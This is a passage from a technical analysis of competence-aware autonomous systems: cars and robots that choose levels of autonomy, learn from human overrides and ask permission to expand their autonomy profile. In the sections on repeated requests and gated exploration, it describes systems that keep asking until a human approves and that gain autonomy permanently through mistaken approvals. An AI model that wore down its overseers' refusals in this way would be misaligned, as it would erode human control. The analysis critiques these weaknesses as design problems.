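Only the autonomy profile $\kappa$ limits the car's use of unsupervised driving, $l_3$. At the start, $\kappa$ permits $l_3$ on clear roads, but not at intersections or behind an obstruction. The simulation adds $l_3$ for a state and action only if the probability of an override is below 0.15. The car's caution at a crowded junction therefore comes from the initial profile and that threshold. No change in the weight on human cost would make the car more cautious there, and a higher weight would make $l_3$ more attractive, since it is the only level with no human cost.

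If the driver is fully predictable, the middle levels are also never the best choice once $\kappa$ has settled. If the driver never overrides, driving alone costs 10, supervision costs 11 and asking permission costs 12. If the driver always overrides, handing over costs 20, supervision costs 21 and asking permission costs 35. Basich and colleagues likewise say in their appendix that, with a perfect model of the human's feedback, neither verified nor supervised autonomy is ever the best choice in their 2023 domains.

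At the difficult junctions, handing over costs only one unit less than supervision, even with a perfectly predictable driver. Some of the simulated drivers are less reliable. They follow fixed rules with a probability called their consistency and otherwise choose a signal at random. With a consistency of 0.8, a driver who ought to override does so with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and supervision and handing over both cost exactly 20. With a consistency of 0.6, the probability falls to 0.8, and supervision costs 19 while handing over still costs 20. The statement in the appendix therefore holds only if the driver is fairly predictable and the planner knows the driver's habits.

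Supervision is still useful while the system is learning. Before $\kappa$ permits $l_3$, supervision has the lowest cost of the permitted levels, 11, if the driver never intervenes. Each manoeuvre without an override is also evidence that the car could operate without the driver.

Basich and colleagues reported in 2020 that the middle levels were not cost-effective in a task set on a campus either, though they did not expect this in every domain. The result could differ where a supervising driver could prevent an accident. If driving unsupervised carried an expected loss of more than 1, supervision with no overrides would have a lower expected cost.

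### Detours

A planner that chooses routes and autonomy levels together can also reduce human effort by changing the route. Crossing an intersection has a cost of 10 if the car can do it alone and 20 if the driver must take over. Each place that needs human control therefore adds 10 to the cost of a route, and a detour is worth taking if it adds less than the cost of the human control it avoids.

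Each extra intersection on the detour costs 10 for the manoeuvre, which cancels the saving from avoiding one difficult junction. Driving along a road costs 1 per step, and the car's chance of reaching the end in any step is proportional to its speed divided by the road's length, so the road's expected cost is proportional to the time it takes to drive. To avoid one difficult junction, the car should therefore accept a road that takes up to ten more steps, if the number of intersections stays the same.

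Two invented routes show how the choice can change as the car learns. Route A has four intersections, two of which need the driver, and 12 units of road. Route B has five intersections, none of which needs the driver, and 17 units of road.

| | Task cost | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| Route B | 67 | 0 | 67 |

With equal weights, Route B is better. Route A would be better if the weight on human cost were below 0.75, because Route B would then add 15 units of task cost to save human effort that the designer valued at less than 15.

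A newly deployed car would choose Route A. At first its profile permits no unsupervised manoeuvre at any intersection, and the car assigns equal probability to an override and to no feedback. The estimated cost of supervision is therefore $11 + 10 \times 0.5 = 16$ at every intersection, less than the 20 for handing over or the 23.5 for asking once. The estimated total is 76 for Route A and 97 for Route B. The car has no reason to avoid the difficult intersections until it learns that they differ from the easy ones.

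The car cannot determine in advance whether a junction will be difficult, because that depends on who is there when it arrives. The simulation gives the planner the probability of pedestrians and blocked views at each place. If the driver is needed at a junction on six trips in ten, the junction adds an expected 6 units to the route.

Basich and colleagues compared the car's routes on four fixed trips before and after 100 episodes of learning. The car learned to avoid single-lane roads and places with many pedestrians or blocked views, such as downtown Amherst and the university campus.

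### Ranking the costs or capping one

A designer who cannot decide how to weigh task cost against human burden can instead rank the two by priority or cap one of them. Basich and colleagues expect either approach to require some changes to the model.

In a *lexicographic* ordering, the planner minimises the most important cost first and uses the next one only to break ties. If task cost comes first, the planner takes Route A, and would do so even if Route B were only one unit longer and saved the driver an hour. If human cost comes first, it takes Route B, however long the detour.

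The position of $\mu$ in the ordering also matters. At an intersection where $\kappa$ excludes $l_3$, all the other levels complete a manoeuvre for the same task cost if nobody refuses. Suppose the car must choose between handing over and supervision, and the override penalty is part of $\mu$. If $\mu$ comes before $\rho$, the car hands over even when the chance of an override is one in a thousand, whereas with $\rho$ first it chooses supervision even when the driver is certain to override.

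Wray and colleagues consider a strict ordering too rigid for this reason, and relax it in two ways. *Slack* lets the planner accept a slightly worse result on the first cost to improve the second. With task cost first and 15 units of slack, the planner could choose Route B. Their orderings can also be conditional, with priorities that depend on the state.

They tried both on real road maps, with a car that could drive itself only where the speed limit was at least 30 miles per hour. The planner minimised travel time, with ten seconds of slack, when the driver was attentive, and minimised the fatigue of manual driving when the driver was tired. On the streets north of Boston Common, it chose a fairly direct route for an attentive driver and a longer route with more autonomous driving for a tired one. On maps of ten American cities, the method took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long to run as a weighted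 sum on an ordinary processor, so computing time is not a strong argument against it.

In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein later extended the approach to cases where the planner cannot observe the whole state. Their driving example minimises time on the road and maximises the time the car drives itself. The second aim differs slightly from reducing human effort, since a longer autonomous stretch scores better even if it saves the driver no effort.

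Some conditional orderings produce policies that no set of weights can reproduce. Wray and colleagues prove this with an example that has four states and two objectives, where the first objective has priority in two of the states and the second in the other two. One pair of states fits the policy only if the weights are exactly 1/3 and 2/3 and the planner breaks ties the right way, while the other pair requires weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A designer who wants priorities to change with the driver's condition may therefore not be able to do so with one fixed set of weights.

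The method would not transfer directly to a competence-aware system. To keep the total loss within a slack of $\delta$, it lets each decision lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is a *discount factor* below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With ten seconds of slack and $\gamma = 0.9$, each decision may lose at most one second. An SSP does not discount ($\gamma = 1$), so the formula would allow no slack. The method's convergence proof also needs an extra assumption about how groups of states with different priorities affect each other.

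With a *constraint*, the planner minimises task cost while keeping the expected human cost below a limit. This may suit an employer who has a fixed number of operator hours but no clear idea of what each hour is worth. Wray and colleagues think constrained models may be more general than their own.

A limit on the average human cost can lead to plans that randomize between routes and exceed the limit on some trips. Suppose the expected human cost per trip must not exceed 10. Route A has a human cost of 20, so a planner that has to pick one route takes Route B, at a task cost of 67. Choosing each route half the time meets the limit exactly and lowers the expected task cost to 59.5, but the driver still bears a human cost of 20 on half the trips. To enforce the limit on every trip, the designer would have to add the human cost so far to the state, which makes the problem larger.

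The coin toss also shows why results for the weighted sum may not hold under a constraint. A policy for a competence-aware system assigns one action and one level to each state, and competence is defined by the level with the lowest expected cost, where cost is a single number. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to choose at random between two levels in the same state, with probabilities that depend on how much of the allowance the rest of the trip uses.

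## When a plan exists and how it is computed

In the journal paper, Basich and colleagues prove that adding a human can turn a solvable problem into one with no proper policy, meaning no policy that is certain to reach the goal. For example, a robot that can cross a lobby alone may never get across if it has to ask permission.

### A human who always refuses

Their Proposition 1 is that some competence-aware systems have no proper policy. They prove this with a system that has only one level of autonomy, at which the robot must ask the human before every action. The robot may attempt the action if the human says yes, but a no rules out that action in the robot's current state. Suppose the robot starts somewhere other than the goal, and the human's probability of saying yes is 0 for every action. The robot can then never leave its initial state, so no policy reaches the goal.

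The domain model makes no difference to this argument. The robot might be one step from the goal, with an action that always works.

The proof holds only if the probability of approval is exactly 0. If the human approves one request in 100, a robot whose action always works succeeds after 100 requests on average, so a policy of asking is proper. A proper policy also exists if the human refuses only some actions and the others still lead to the goal.

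Supervised autonomy can fail in the same way. If a driver overrides every attempt to pass a parked truck and then always stays behind it, the car never gets past.

A planner can also be wrong about whether a proper policy exists, because it has only an estimate of the human's behaviour. Suppose it estimates the chance of a yes by counting answers, starting with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. After ten refusals in a row, the estimated chance is 1/12, so the expected number of further requests needed to get a yes is 12. The planner's model still has a proper policy, even if the human will never agree.

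The other condition for an optimal policy is that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost. In the journal version, this condition still holds when a human is added, as long as task cost has a positive weight. If a designer set that weight to 0 to minimise human effort alone, a car with no cost of autonomy could drive round the block unsupervised forever at zero total cost.

### A level that always completes the action

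As a remedy, Basich and colleagues suggest including a level of autonomy that completes any action with certainty, possibly at a high cost. In the standard example this level is $l_0$, no autonomy. If the task has a solution, the planner can always fall back on having the human carry it out. The fallback also limits the expected cost. In the navigation simulation, handing over at an intersection costs 20, so the planner never has to accept a plan whose expected cost of getting through the intersection is more than 20.

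A proper policy exists whenever the permitted actions and autonomy levels give some chance, even if not a certainty, of eventually reaching the goal from every state, as in the sticky door example.

The guarantee assumes that the human is present, agrees to take over and then makes progress. The fallback is weaker if the driver may decide to stay behind the truck. In their simulation of overtaking, Basich and colleagues assume that a driver who takes control completes the whole manoeuvre.

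The autonomy profile $\kappa$ must also permit the fallback, which rules that are sensible individually can together forbid. Basich and colleagues give the example of a rule against handing control to a drowsy driver. If the driver becomes drowsy inside a school zone where the car may not drive itself, $\kappa$ leaves no level at which anyone can drive. Checking each rule separately would not reveal this problem. The designer could fix it by adding an action such as pulling over, exempting that action from one of the rules, and modeling the chance that the driver recovers.

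### Dead ends

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a particular policy. Both definitions are useful here, because a state in which the human refuses every request is a dead end for a policy that keeps asking, but not for one that hands over control. If the designer removes $l_0$ from $\kappa$ in that state and leaves only verified autonomy, the state becomes a dead end for every permitted policy.

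A designer can change $\kappa$ to free a robot that is stuck only because of the rules and a stubborn human, but no choice of $\kappa$ will free Zilberstein's Mars rover once its battery is drained.

A dead end does little harm if the robot can avoid it from its initial state. Suppose a guard in the west wing of a building refuses every request, but a delivery robot can always reach its destination through the east wing. The robot has no proper policy in the strict sense, because it could not finish from the west wing. But if it always starts in the lobby, it only needs a policy for the places it might visit. Kolobov and colleagues extend the SSP to such cases, and Basich and colleagues cite this work for systems in which $\kappa$ or the human's responses create dead ends away from the initial state.

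If every policy risks a dead end, they all have infinite expected cost, so the planner cannot use expected cost to choose between them. One solution is to assign a finite penalty $D$ to dead ends, but if the penalty applies only there, a state that can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose $D = 100$ and a robot's only action costs 10.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is $10.1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100.1$, which is higher than the dead end's cost of 100.

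Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the planner give up in any state for a penalty of $D$. They prove that this turns the problem back into an ordinary SSP, because giving up acts like an action that always leads to a goal. Like $l_0$, giving up guarantees a way out at a known penalty, but only $l_0$ still gets the parcel delivered.

The result depends on the size of the penalty $D$. In one of their examples, a safe action costs 3, while a gamble costs 1 and has a 0.5 chance of ending in a dead end. With $D = 4$, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner could choose either. When no saving in cost can justify a greater risk of failure, as when climbers might die on Everest, they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and using cost only to break ties. A large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies. A penalty of 500 was enough on all their benchmark problems,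 and solving them this way was at least ten times faster.

### Asking again after a refusal

A less obvious problem arises when the human approves requests only some of the time. A refusal leaves the domain state unchanged, and the model treats each request as independent of earlier ones, so a plan can repeat a request until the human approves it.

At an intersection in the navigation simulation, each request costs 12 and each refusal adds 3. Let $r$ again be the probability of a refusal. If the car keeps asking until the driver agrees, and the driver never overrides an approved manoeuvre, the expected cost $x$ satisfies $x = 12 + 3r + rx$, so

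$$x = \frac{12 + 3r}{1 - r}.$$

The break-even point between asking and handing over is about 0.35, the same as for a car that asks only once, because a refusal changes nothing in the planner's model. If asking was the best choice before the refusal, it still is afterwards. With these values, supervision has a lower cost than asking, so the loop matters only where $\kappa$ rules out both supervised and unsupervised autonomy.

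A person who has just refused would probably refuse again. Suppose a driver refuses the first request with probability 0.3 and every later one with probability 0.9. A planner that uses 0.3 throughout calculates an expected cost of about 18.4 for asking repeatedly. The true expected cost is 57, because after a first refusal the car needs ten more requests on average. Asking once and then handing over would have an expected cost of 18.9.

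Learning from these refusals can instead lead the planner to make too few requests. The car now makes four requests per intersection on average, and the driver refuses three of them. If the planner pools all the requests, it estimates the refusal probability at 0.75 and stops asking, although asking once still has a slightly lower expected cost than handing over immediately.

The stored level sometimes prevents both mistakes. If the car reaches the intersection unsupervised, the stored level is $l_3$ for its first request and $l_1$ for any further requests, so the planner can learn separate refusal probabilities for first and repeated requests. But if the car has just used verified autonomy on the road, the stored level is $l_1$ from the start, and the planner cannot distinguish the two.

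Asking again is sometimes reasonable, because a driver might refuse when there is a cyclist the car cannot see and agree a moment later when the cyclist has gone. Drawing a new random answer to each request is a reasonable model of that refusal, but not of a refusal by a driver who thinks the car is bad at left turns.

In their navigation experiments, Basich and colleagues require the car to choose a different action after a refusal. A policy cannot follow this rule using the formal state alone, because the state at an intersection contains the car's location and heading, the traffic and visibility, and the last autonomy level, but not the refused action. The designer could add the refused action to the state or have a separate program enforce the rule. With a separate program, however, the planner would base its costs on repeated requests that the car is not allowed to make.

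Even with this memory, the rule might not end the loop. The car can also wait at an intersection, which costs 1, plus 1 for supervision. If the rule covers only the next action, the car can ask, wait and ask again. If the driver never overrides the wait, the expected cost is $(12 + 5r)/(1 - r)$, and the break-even point falls only from about 0.35 to 0.32. The rule's wording also doesn't make clear whether the driver making the same turn by hand counts as a different action.

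### Labelled real-time dynamic programming

To solve a competence-aware system, a planner can use any standard SSP method. The simplest is value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state again and again until the costs stop changing. For their 2023 experiments, Basich and colleagues used labelled real-time dynamic programming (LRTDP), which Bonet and Geffner (2003), in *Labeled RTDP*, introduced. It concentrates on the states that a good plan might visit from the initial state:

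1. Give every state an estimated cost that is no higher than its true optimal cost. Zero is always safe.
2. Simulate a trip from the initial state. At each state, calculate the expected cost of every permitted action and level from the current estimates. Make the lowest of these the state's new estimate, take that action at that level, and draw the next state at random from the transition probabilities.
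3. End the trip on reaching the goal or a state already labelled as solved.
4. Go back through the visited states, starting with the last. For each one, check all the states that the current best choices could lead to. If another update would barely change any of their estimates, label them all as solved. Otherwise, update them and simulate another trip.
5. Stop when the initial state has the label.

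Low starting cost estimates make untried options look good, so the planner keeps trying an option until its estimate rises above that of a better one. It can skip options that look poor even on an optimistic estimate. The earlier, unlabelled method converges slowly because its simulated trips rarely visit unlikely states. Labelling addresses this by checking those states directly in step 4.

Suppose the goal is just beyond an intersection, the car can only ask or hand over, and the driver refuses with probability 0.5. If we ignore the stored level, the estimated cost from the intersection starts at 0. In the first update, asking appears to cost $13.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 13.5$, which is less than the cost of 20 for handing over, so the estimate becomes 13.5. In the second, asking costs $13.5 + 0.5 \times 13.5 = 20.25$, so handing over is better and the estimate becomes 20. Further updates change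 nothing, and the planner labels the intersection as solved.

If the driver always refuses and the car cannot hand over, each update adds 15 to the estimate, which rises from 15 to 30 to 45 without converging, and the simulated trip never ends. Kolobov and colleagues warn that LRTDP may keep updating dead ends forever in this way, although a small change to the algorithm prevents it. If the car could give up for a penalty of 500, the estimate would stop rising after 34 updates.

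The planner must solve the problem again when its estimate of the human's behaviour changes enough to matter. It can start from the old costs only if they are still no higher than the new optimal costs. If the human agrees more often than expected, the old costs may be too high, and the planner might overlook a good option.

### How levels enlarge the problem

The overtaking simulation has about 50 domain states. The car can be in one of five positions, an oncoming vehicle can be in one of four positions or out of sight, and that vehicle either has or has not given way. The car can wait, edge out or go. Basich and colleagues use three autonomy levels (no autonomy, supervised autonomy and unsupervised autonomy) and initially permit only the first two.

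| | States | Actions in each state | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| All three levels permitted | 150 | 9 | 1,350 |
| No autonomy and supervised autonomy only | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| One level only | 50 | 3 | 150 |

A model with three autonomy levels has nine times as many state-action pairs as the domain model, because it combines each level with every state and every action. Four levels would give 16 times as many. The computation for each pair grows much less, because the chosen level determines the level stored in the next state.

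The autonomy profile $\kappa$ reduces the number of actions and sometimes the number of states. If the car never drives unsupervised and does not start in a state that stores that level, it never reaches such a state. The problem grows again as $\kappa$ permits more levels. If $\kappa$ permits exactly one level for each state and action, Basich and colleagues note that the problem is no harder to solve than the domain model, but the designer has then chosen every level in advance.

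The initial profile in the navigation simulation reduces the problem less. For each intersection and heading, there are 20 combinations of pedestrians, visibility and other vehicles, and five actions, which gives 100 state-action pairs. With four autonomy levels, this becomes 1,600 pairs, because each state stores a level and each action is also assigned one. Excluding unsupervised autonomy ($l_3$) at intersections removes only a quarter of them, because the car can still arrive from a clear road with $l_3$ as its stored level.

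Storing the last refused action would add comparatively few states. A refusal always leaves $l_1$ as the stored level, so only the states with that level need the extra information. The number of states for each intersection and heading would rise from 80 to 180.

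## Which levels are permitted and what counts as competence

The autonomy profile $\kappa$ affects the size of the problem and restricts which plans the system may follow. Basich and colleagues call a policy *allowed* if, in every state, it uses a level that $\kappa$ permits for the chosen action. The planner searches only the allowed policies for one with the lowest expected cost.

### Four kinds of constraint

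Basich and colleagues give an example of each kind of constraint for a self-driving car:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The car may not hand control to a drowsy driver |
| Legal | The car may not drive itself in a school zone |
| Technical | The car may not drive itself in snow, which interferes with its perception |
| Tentative | The car starts at $l_1$ when it cannot see the oncoming lane, but may later learn to edge out at $l_3$ |

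Ethical, legal and technical constraints stay fixed for the whole deployment. Tentative constraints give the system and the human time to get used to each other, and the system can later relax them.

The profile does not distinguish constraints that must stay fixed from those that may be relaxed. It holds a set of levels for a school zone and another for an unfamiliar road, and the formal procedure for adding levels treats both alike. A driver who mistakenly approved a new level could let the car drive itself past a school. To prevent this, the designer has to keep a separate list of entries that nobody may change.

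If the designers knew exactly how the human would respond, they might not need to use $\kappa$ to forbid any levels. For example, a driver who always overrides the car in a school zone enforces the law even without a constraint in $\kappa$. Basich and colleagues see this as a choice of how to divide the work between the designers, who can write the constraints down, and the operator, who can enforce them on the road. Relying on the operator is risky at $l_3$, because the car may be empty.

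### Choosing a starting profile

Adding a level to $\kappa$ can never raise the lowest expected cost in the planner's model, because every plan that was available before is still available. At an intersection in the navigation simulation, the lowest cost depends on the profile and the driver as follows:

| Permitted levels | Driver never overrides | Driver always overrides |
|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ only | 20 | 20 |
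| $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_2$ | 11 | 20 |
| All four | 10 | 10 |

When all four levels are permitted, the car drives itself through an intersection where the driver would always have stepped in. The planner's model doesn't include accidents at intersections, so this appears to reduce the cost by 10.

Permitting exactly one level for each state and action makes the problem no harder to solve than the domain model, but it may exclude the best policy. Depending on the starting profile, the system may never reach that policy later. If the designer sets no limits, the best policy is included, but the search is slower and the system can act at levels nobody wants.

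Basich and colleagues recommend something in between, with strict limits where failure would be serious and looser ones elsewhere. For a car, they would set strict limits around pedestrians, in poor visibility and at large intersections with several vehicles, and looser ones on highways if early tests suggest that the risk is low. Designers must still judge the risks before deployment. Erring towards strictness seems wise, because the system has a procedure for loosening $\kappa$ but none for tightening it.

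### Competence belongs to the robot and the human together

The best level to permit is the system's *competence* for that state and action. Basich and colleagues define it as

$$\chi(\bar s, a) = \arg\min_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \; q^*\big(\bar s, (a, l); \lambda^{\mathcal H}\big).$$

Here $\lambda^{\mathcal H}$ is the human's true feedback profile, and $q^*$ is the expected total cost of attempting action $a$ at level $l$ now and following the best policy afterwards. Competence is therefore a level specific to each action. At the same junction, a car might have competence $l_3$ for going straight and $l_0$ for turning left.

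Other researchers usually treat competence as a measure of performance, such as a classifier's accuracy or the set of problems that a program can solve. Basich and colleagues instead draw on ideas about human workers, in which a competent employee knows when to work alone, when to ask for help and what kind of help to ask for. Their definition also does not require an arbitrary threshold above which a system counts as competent.

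Because $\lambda^{\mathcal H}$ appears in the definition, the same machine can have different competences with different people. Suppose a car can either hand over control, at a cost of 20, or turn under supervision, at a cost of $11 + 10o$, where $o$ is the probability of an override. With a relaxed driver who overrides 5% of turns, supervision costs 11.5 and the competence is $l_2$. With a nervous driver who overrides 95% of turns, supervision costs 20.5 and the competence is $l_0$. Basich and colleagues accept this, writing that the system is only as competent as the human believes it to be. Mahmud and colleagues likewise describe competence as the ability to operate in a shared-autonomy setting, which differs from technical capacity.

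Competence also depends on the costs the designer sets. If the driver overrides 60% of turns, supervision costs 17 and handing over costs 20. If the designer halves the weight on human cost, these fall to 16.5 and 15. This change alone lowers the car's competence from $l_2$ to $l_0$.

### The definition and the experiments disagree

The minimum in the definition is taken over every level, including levels the human would never permit. In the navigation simulation, this gives a competence of $l_3$ everywhere, because driving alone always has the lowest cost. In the appendix to the same paper, however, Basich and colleagues give the competence as $l_0$ wherever the driver would override or disapprove, and as $l_3$ elsewhere.

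A perfectly consistent driver always takes over at the right turn with a blocked view, a pedestrian and another vehicle. The lowest cost there is 10, at $l_3$, but the appendix gives $l_0$.

The definition matches the appendix only if the minimum runs over the levels that the human would permit:

$$\chi(\bar s, a) = \arg\min_{l \in \kappa^{\mathcal H}(s,a)} \; q^*\big(\bar s, (a, l); \lambda^{\mathcal H}\big).$$

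Basich and colleagues define $\kappa^{\mathcal H}(s,a)$ as the set of levels the human will allow with nonzero probability, but they leave this set out of the definition of competence. They probably meant to include it, because their convergence theorem requires competence to be reachable through levels that all belong to the set.

Allowing overrides at $l_3$ would not remove the disagreement. If the driver overrode as often as under supervision, and at the same penalty, driving alone would cost $10 + 10o$. This is always one unit less than the cost of supervision, and it equals the cost of handing over only when the driver overrides every time.

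With the correction, the low competence at difficult junctions comes entirely from the driver's refusal, because every turn in this simulation succeeds.

The phrase "with nonzero probability" causes another problem. A driver who answers at random one time in ten will occasionally permit any level, so $\kappa^{\mathcal H}$ contains all four levels and the competence is $l_3$ everywhere again. A practical definition would need a minimum probability of permission, which is the kind of threshold that Basich and colleagues wanted to avoid.

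### Gated exploration

A system cannot learn how people respond to a level that it never uses. If the starting profile excludes the level that equals its competence, it has to find some way of trying that level. Basich and colleagues use a procedure called *gated exploration*, which works as follows for a given state and action:

1. Pick a level at random from those that $\kappa$ permits and those adjacent to them.
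2. If $\kappa$ already permits the level, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, ask the human whether the system may use it.
4. If the human agrees, add the level to $\kappa$. If not, leave $\kappa$ as it is.

In their example, a car may at first overtake only at $l_0$, $l_1$ or $l_2$. It learns that the driver rarely overrides it by day, with a clear view and little traffic, and estimates that $l_3$ would have a lower cost. It then asks the driver to permit $l_3$ under those conditions.

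The definition doesn't specify how to pick the level. In the experiments, Basich and colleagues start from a standard formula that gives each level a weight of $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is its estimated cost, so lower-cost levels are picked more often. At an intersection where the driver never overrides and later costs are equal, this gives $l_3$, unsupervised driving, a probability of about two thirds. Where the driver always overrides, the other levels cost at least 20 and the probability of $l_3$ rises above 0.999. Unsupervised driving is therefore picked most often at the intersections where the driver objects to the car's driving.

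To make the choice more even, the program keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each level, which rises while the level goes unpicked and resets to 0 when it is picked. The program samples a level using weights based on these scores, so no eligible level can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. The car will still keep proposing $l_3$ at difficult junctions, and only the human's answer prevents it from driving there alone.

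No human answered these requests in the experiments. The program added $l_3$ if the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in the navigation simulation, or below 0.05 in the more dangerous overtaking simulation. Suppose the car estimates this likelihood by counting, starting with one imaginary override and one imaginary manoeuvre without an override. The estimate would fall below 0.15 after five manoeuvres in a row without an override, and below 0.05 after 19. A driver who overrides 30% of the time would allow five manoeuvres in a row with probability 0.17, and 19 with probability 0.001. The experiments used a more elaborate estimate, so these numbers only illustrate how much the threshold matters.

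The thresholds also limit the car's autonomy when its driver is unreliable. A simulated driver with a consistency of 0.6 answers at random 40% of the time, so they override 20% of even the easiest manoeuvres. This exceeds the threshold of 0.15, so a car that knew the true rate would not add $l_3$ at any intersection. In the overtaking simulation, the driver's consistency would have to exceed 0.9 to meet the threshold.

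### What level-safety guarantees

A system is *level-safe* if $\kappa(s,a) \subseteq \kappa^{\mathcal H}(s,a)$ for every state and action, so it may use only levels the human would permit. Basich and colleagues prove that a system that starts level-safe and follows gated exploration stays level-safe. This holds because the profile $\kappa$ changes only when the human agrees to a new level, and any level the human agrees to belongs to $\kappa^{\mathcal H}$ by definition.

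The word "safe" refers only to the human's permission. A level-safe car can still crash if the driver overrates it.

The proof also assumes that the designers start with a level-safe profile, which requires them to know something about $\kappa^{\mathcal H}$ in advance. At the difficult junctions in the navigation simulation, the starting profile permits supervision ($l_2$), although a perfectly consistent driver overrides every supervised turn there. The simulated car is not level-safe even at the start if such a driver counts as not allowing $l_2$, but it may be if the driver counts as allowing $l_2$ and then overriding the car.

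Gated exploration does not limit how often the system can repeat a request. If a driver agrees by mistake to one request in 100, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 requests is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the requests continue. The system stays level-safe throughout, because a level that the driver allows one time in 100 belongs to $\kappa^{\mathcal H}$.

Because the procedure never removes a level, permitting one by mistake is permanent, while refusing one by mistake only delays the system. The system may also not discover from experience that a level was wrongly permitted. In the navigation simulation, the driver never overrides at $l_3$, so the car receives no signal that it should have stayed under supervision.

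Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, treat mistakes of this kind differently in a framework for AI agents that do professional work. An agent gains more autonomy in a skill only if people have been correcting it less often and a person authorises the change. If the correction rate rises too far, the system automatically withdraws the extra autonomy, and the agent needs new authorisation to regain it. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting test cases. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers and did not test the rules for gaining and losing autonomy.

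### The convergence theorem

Level-safety alone would not be much of an achievement, because a car that always hands over to a willing driver is level-safe. Basich and colleagues therefore also want the system to be *level-optimal*, which means that in every state its policy uses the level that equals its competence for the chosen action. They prove that it will become level-optimal as the number of feedback signals grows without limit, under these conditions:

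- **Stationary feedback.** Each signal is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which depends only on the current state, the last level, the action and the chosen level.
- **No starvation.** The system keeps receiving signals for every state and action.
- **A permitted path.** The starting profile is level-safe, and a chain of adjacent levels leads from it to the competence for each state and action. The human would permit every level in the chain.
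- **Exploration, then exploitation.** The system follows gated exploration until another signal would be worth almost nothing. From then on it always uses the permitted level with the lowest estimated cost.

The proof relies on the law of large numbers. With enough signals, the estimated feedback profile approaches the true one, and one more signal no longer changes which level looks best. Gated exploration has some chance of taking each step along the permitted path, so the right level eventually enters $\kappa$. The system then chooses that level because it has the lowest estimated cost.

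Because the car can reach a new level only along a permitted path, a strict starting profile can permanently rule out the best policy. Suppose a driver will supervise but refuses to answer requests for approval. If $\kappa$ starts with $l_0$ alone, the only new level the car can propose is $l_1$. This driver will never permit $l_1$, so the car never reaches $l_2$ or $l_3$. A car that started with both $l_0$ and $l_2$ could later propose $l_3$.

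The definition of competence can determine whether this condition holds. If competence is $l_3$ at a junction where the driver will never permit $l_3$, no permitted path leads to that level and the theorem does not apply. The theorem can apply there if competence is instead defined using the minimum over $\kappa^{\mathcal H}$.

The stopping rule is harder to reconcile with the proof. Suppose a car can hand over or drive under supervision, and the driver overrides with probability 0.8. Supervision costs 19 on average, while handing over costs 20. If the driver happens to override the first 17 supervised manoeuvres, the car, counting as before, estimates the override probability at $18/19$ and the cost of supervision at about 20.5. One manoeuvre without an override would lower these estimates only to $18/20$ and 20, which is no better than handing over. Another signal therefore has no value,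 and the car stops exploring however small the designer makes the threshold. It hands over from then on and receives no more signals about supervision.

Such a run has a probability of about 2%. The theorem can exclude it only if "no starvation" covers every level as well as every state and action, and the stopping rule can break that condition. The proof assumes that the estimate equals the true value when the system stops, but this is guaranteed only in the limit. A designer could avoid the problem by letting the system occasionally try other permitted levels for as long as it runs, at some extra cost.

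### What convergence leaves out

The theorem does not give a rate. Suppose a certain combination of pedestrians and traffic occurs on one trip in 200, and a car needs five manoeuvres without an override before it can add $l_3$ in that situation. Even with a driver who never objects, this takes 1,000 trips on average.

Stationary feedback implies that the human understands the system well from the first day. Basich and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, but expect people's responses to settle if the system's abilities stay the same. Early mistakes then slowly lose their influence. If a new driver needlessly overrides the first ten manoeuvres and none after that, the count-based estimate of the override probability falls below 0.15 only after another 62 manoeuvres. Basich and colleagues suggest a training period in which the human watches the system, together with standard criteria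 for feedback.

These measures matter because convergence does not protect against a human who is consistently wrong. If a driver always overrides left turns the car can make safely, the feedback is stationary and the car learns to hand over control at each of them. Feedback is just as consistent from a driver who never overrides turns the car makes badly. In their work on refining the state space, Basich and colleagues assume that the human knows enough to stop any action the system cannot perform. Mahmud and colleagues later described the human in the original model as a "stationary black box oracle".

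A system can also be level-optimal without choosing the best action. Suppose a car overestimates the cost of turning left at a junction and always goes straight at $l_3$. If $l_3$ is its competence for going straight, the car is level-optimal in that state, even if turning left would have a lower cost. Because it never turns left, it never receives the signals that would correct its estimate, which is why the theorem has to exclude starvation.

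Basich and colleagues point out that a level-optimal system may still have low competence. In one of their examples, a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and its state does not include which kind of door it faces. A human who correctly lets it open only the push doors will seem to the robot to answer at random. If half the doors are of each kind and the costs are those of the navigation simulation, the human overrides half the attempts, and the best permitted level is supervision, at a cost of 16 per door. A robot that could tell the doors apart would open push doors unsupervised at a cost of 10 and hand over pull doors at a cost of 20, for an average of 15.

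## What the simulated experiments found

The convergence theorem does not show how many responses a system needs before it chooses the right levels, so any estimate has to come from experiments. Basich and colleagues ran three in 2020, two with a delivery robot and one with a car, and ran further tests with a simulated car for the 2023 paper. Their main measure was the share of states in which the system is level-optimal.

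### A delivery robot on a campus

The robot carries packages between rooms on a simulated campus, where the obstacles are crosswalks and doors. Crosswalks can have no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Some also have a poor view of the road, but the robot's state does not record this. Doors are blue, green or red, and the meaning of each colour changes from building to building. The robot can see the colour, but it has to learn from the human's responses which doors it may open. Its profile $\kappa$ initially permits only $l_0$ and $l_1$ at obstacles. The robot may act alone elsewhere.

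In the first experiment the robot repeated a single delivery. Basich and colleagues give the share of its actions at each level:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$, no autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| $l_1$, verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
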